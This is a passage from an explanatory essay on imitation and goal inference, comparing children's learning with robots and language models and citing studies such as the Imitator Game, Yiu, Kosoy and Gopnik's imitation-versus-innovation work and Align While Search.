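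This is inverse planning with a much larger set of possible goals. Suppose a mug stays upright in one in 20 of the easy ways to put it on a coaster. A demonstration with an upright mug is then 20 times as likely if the person meant to keep it upright as if they didn't, and three such demonstrations are 8,000 times as likely.

The inference also depends on what the planner is designed to minimize. Putting the mug straight on the coaster looks more sensible than pulling the coaster closer first, unless the planner includes the risk of a spill. Gergely's infants seem to have needed to consider a similarly broad range of drawbacks.

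In a simulated world of flat shapes, the system succeeded in new scenes 59% of the time after three demonstrations of tasks about position and order. A vision-language model that proposed programs without the planner's scores succeeded 22% of the time. When the tasks also involved conditions or counting, the system's success rate fell to 24% and the model's to 14%.

The system recovered the intention behind three of the four tasks tested on a real robot arm, whether it had one demonstration or three. Its plans for new scenes achieved the intended result 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, the rate after three demonstrations was 10%. These figures are for the plans only, and the arm sometimes missed or dropped objects when carrying them out. Four tasks are too few to estimate how often the system would find the right goal on other tasks,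 but the comparison is good evidence that checking goals against a planner helped.

### Transmission and innovation

Language models learn much of what they can do by predicting the next word in text written by people, which Hillier and colleagues describe as arguably a form of imitation. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argued that such models are best understood as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries. On this view, they very efficiently transmit what people already know but do not discover new things about the world.

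In one of their tests, participants had to choose something to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The options were a coffee lid, which people associate with coffee; a plant pot, which would work; and a succulent. Across problems like this, 42 children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time, and 30 adults 96% of the time. Five language models did much worse, although they were nearly as good as people at identifying which objects go together.

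Another test used a machine that lit up when certain blocks were on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks, while language models struggled to do so from written records of the children's attempts. The comparison was uneven because only the children could choose their own experiments.

The claim is out of date as a general limit on AI. By late 2026, AI systems had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, with proofs they couldn't have copied from anyone. But developers also train such systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and so gives the systems something to learn from besides human text. Their success is therefore compatible with the narrower claim that imitation alone is not enough for innovation. Mathematical proofs also don't test whether a system can find a new use for a plant pot, and the 2023 results are weak evidence of how current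 models would do.

Yiu and colleagues left open whether large models imitate as children do, including whether they reproduce unnecessary details. Researchers could show a model a video of someone tapping a transparent box with a toy inside and then opening it, and ask the model either to get the toy or to "dax". A model that tapped after both requests would be copying indiscriminately, while one that tapped only when asked to dax would be responding much as preschoolers did. The box and the unnecessary actions would have to be new, because the model's training data may include descriptions of the experiments with children.

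### Which lessons apply to machines

The evidence from machines is strongest for changed layouts. Hillier and colleagues describe simulated agents that did well while they could follow an expert but failed once it left, much like some of the learners in Keßler and colleagues' simulations. Researchers overcame this by giving the agent a memory, making it attend to the expert, removing the expert at times during training and varying the surroundings. In the Imitator Game, rearranging the objects made little difference on real robots, probably because the training included rearranged scenes. So a machine with varied enough training can cope with a new layout without explicitly inferring the goal.

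Training on an expert's actions without such measures may not be enough. In *Align While Search* (2025), a language model looked for objects in simulated homes with different layouts. Only 21% of its action sequences were distinct, compared with 50% for an agent using a method designed to adapt its search, and the repetition continued after further training on expert searches. Some repetition is reasonable, since a person looking for a mug might start in the kitchen in any home. The model, GPT-4o-mini, is much less capable than current models.

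When a step works through a hidden mechanism, the argument about robots rests on analogy with people. A robot that inferred the goal of preparing cassava, but whose planner had no information about cyanide, could leave out the final two-day wait, like a cook who thinks that only the bitterness matters. The rule for when to copy an opaque step also applies to the robot. Practising in simulation would help only if the simulation included the cyanide.

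The evidence on conventions is partial. Zandonati and colleagues used some arbitrary tasks, such as putting the largest triangle in one corner and the other triangles in another. Their system could learn rules like these, which shows that goal inference can preserve a pattern with no practical purpose. It doesn't show that a machine can tell a convention from a personal habit, as children seem to try to do when they correct a puppet, so that part of the comparison is still an analogy.

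Machines also provide some evidence about how imitators can handle an incompetent demonstrator. A policy trained to copy an expert's actions can reproduce the expert's mistakes, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe methods that reduce the expert's influence when the demonstrations seem unreliable. Goal inference can treat a clumsy movement as noise, but inferring a goal from a complete failure is harder. The system built by Zandonati and colleagues rejects any goal that the demonstration did not achieve, so if a person dropped a block on the way to a bowl, it could not infer from that attempt that the block belonged in the bowl. By contrast, Meltzoff's 18-month-olds completed most of the actions they had only seen an adult fail to complete, though they may or may not have done so by reading the adult's intention.

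The same system inferred the wrong goal in every trial of one of its four real tasks. A robot with a good planner could then pursue the wrong goal competently in every new scene, whereas a cloned policy would be more likely to fumble. The system keeps only its most probable explanation, but Zandonati and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty between explanations to make learning interactive. For example, a robot unsure whether the order of the utensils matters could ask before it starts.
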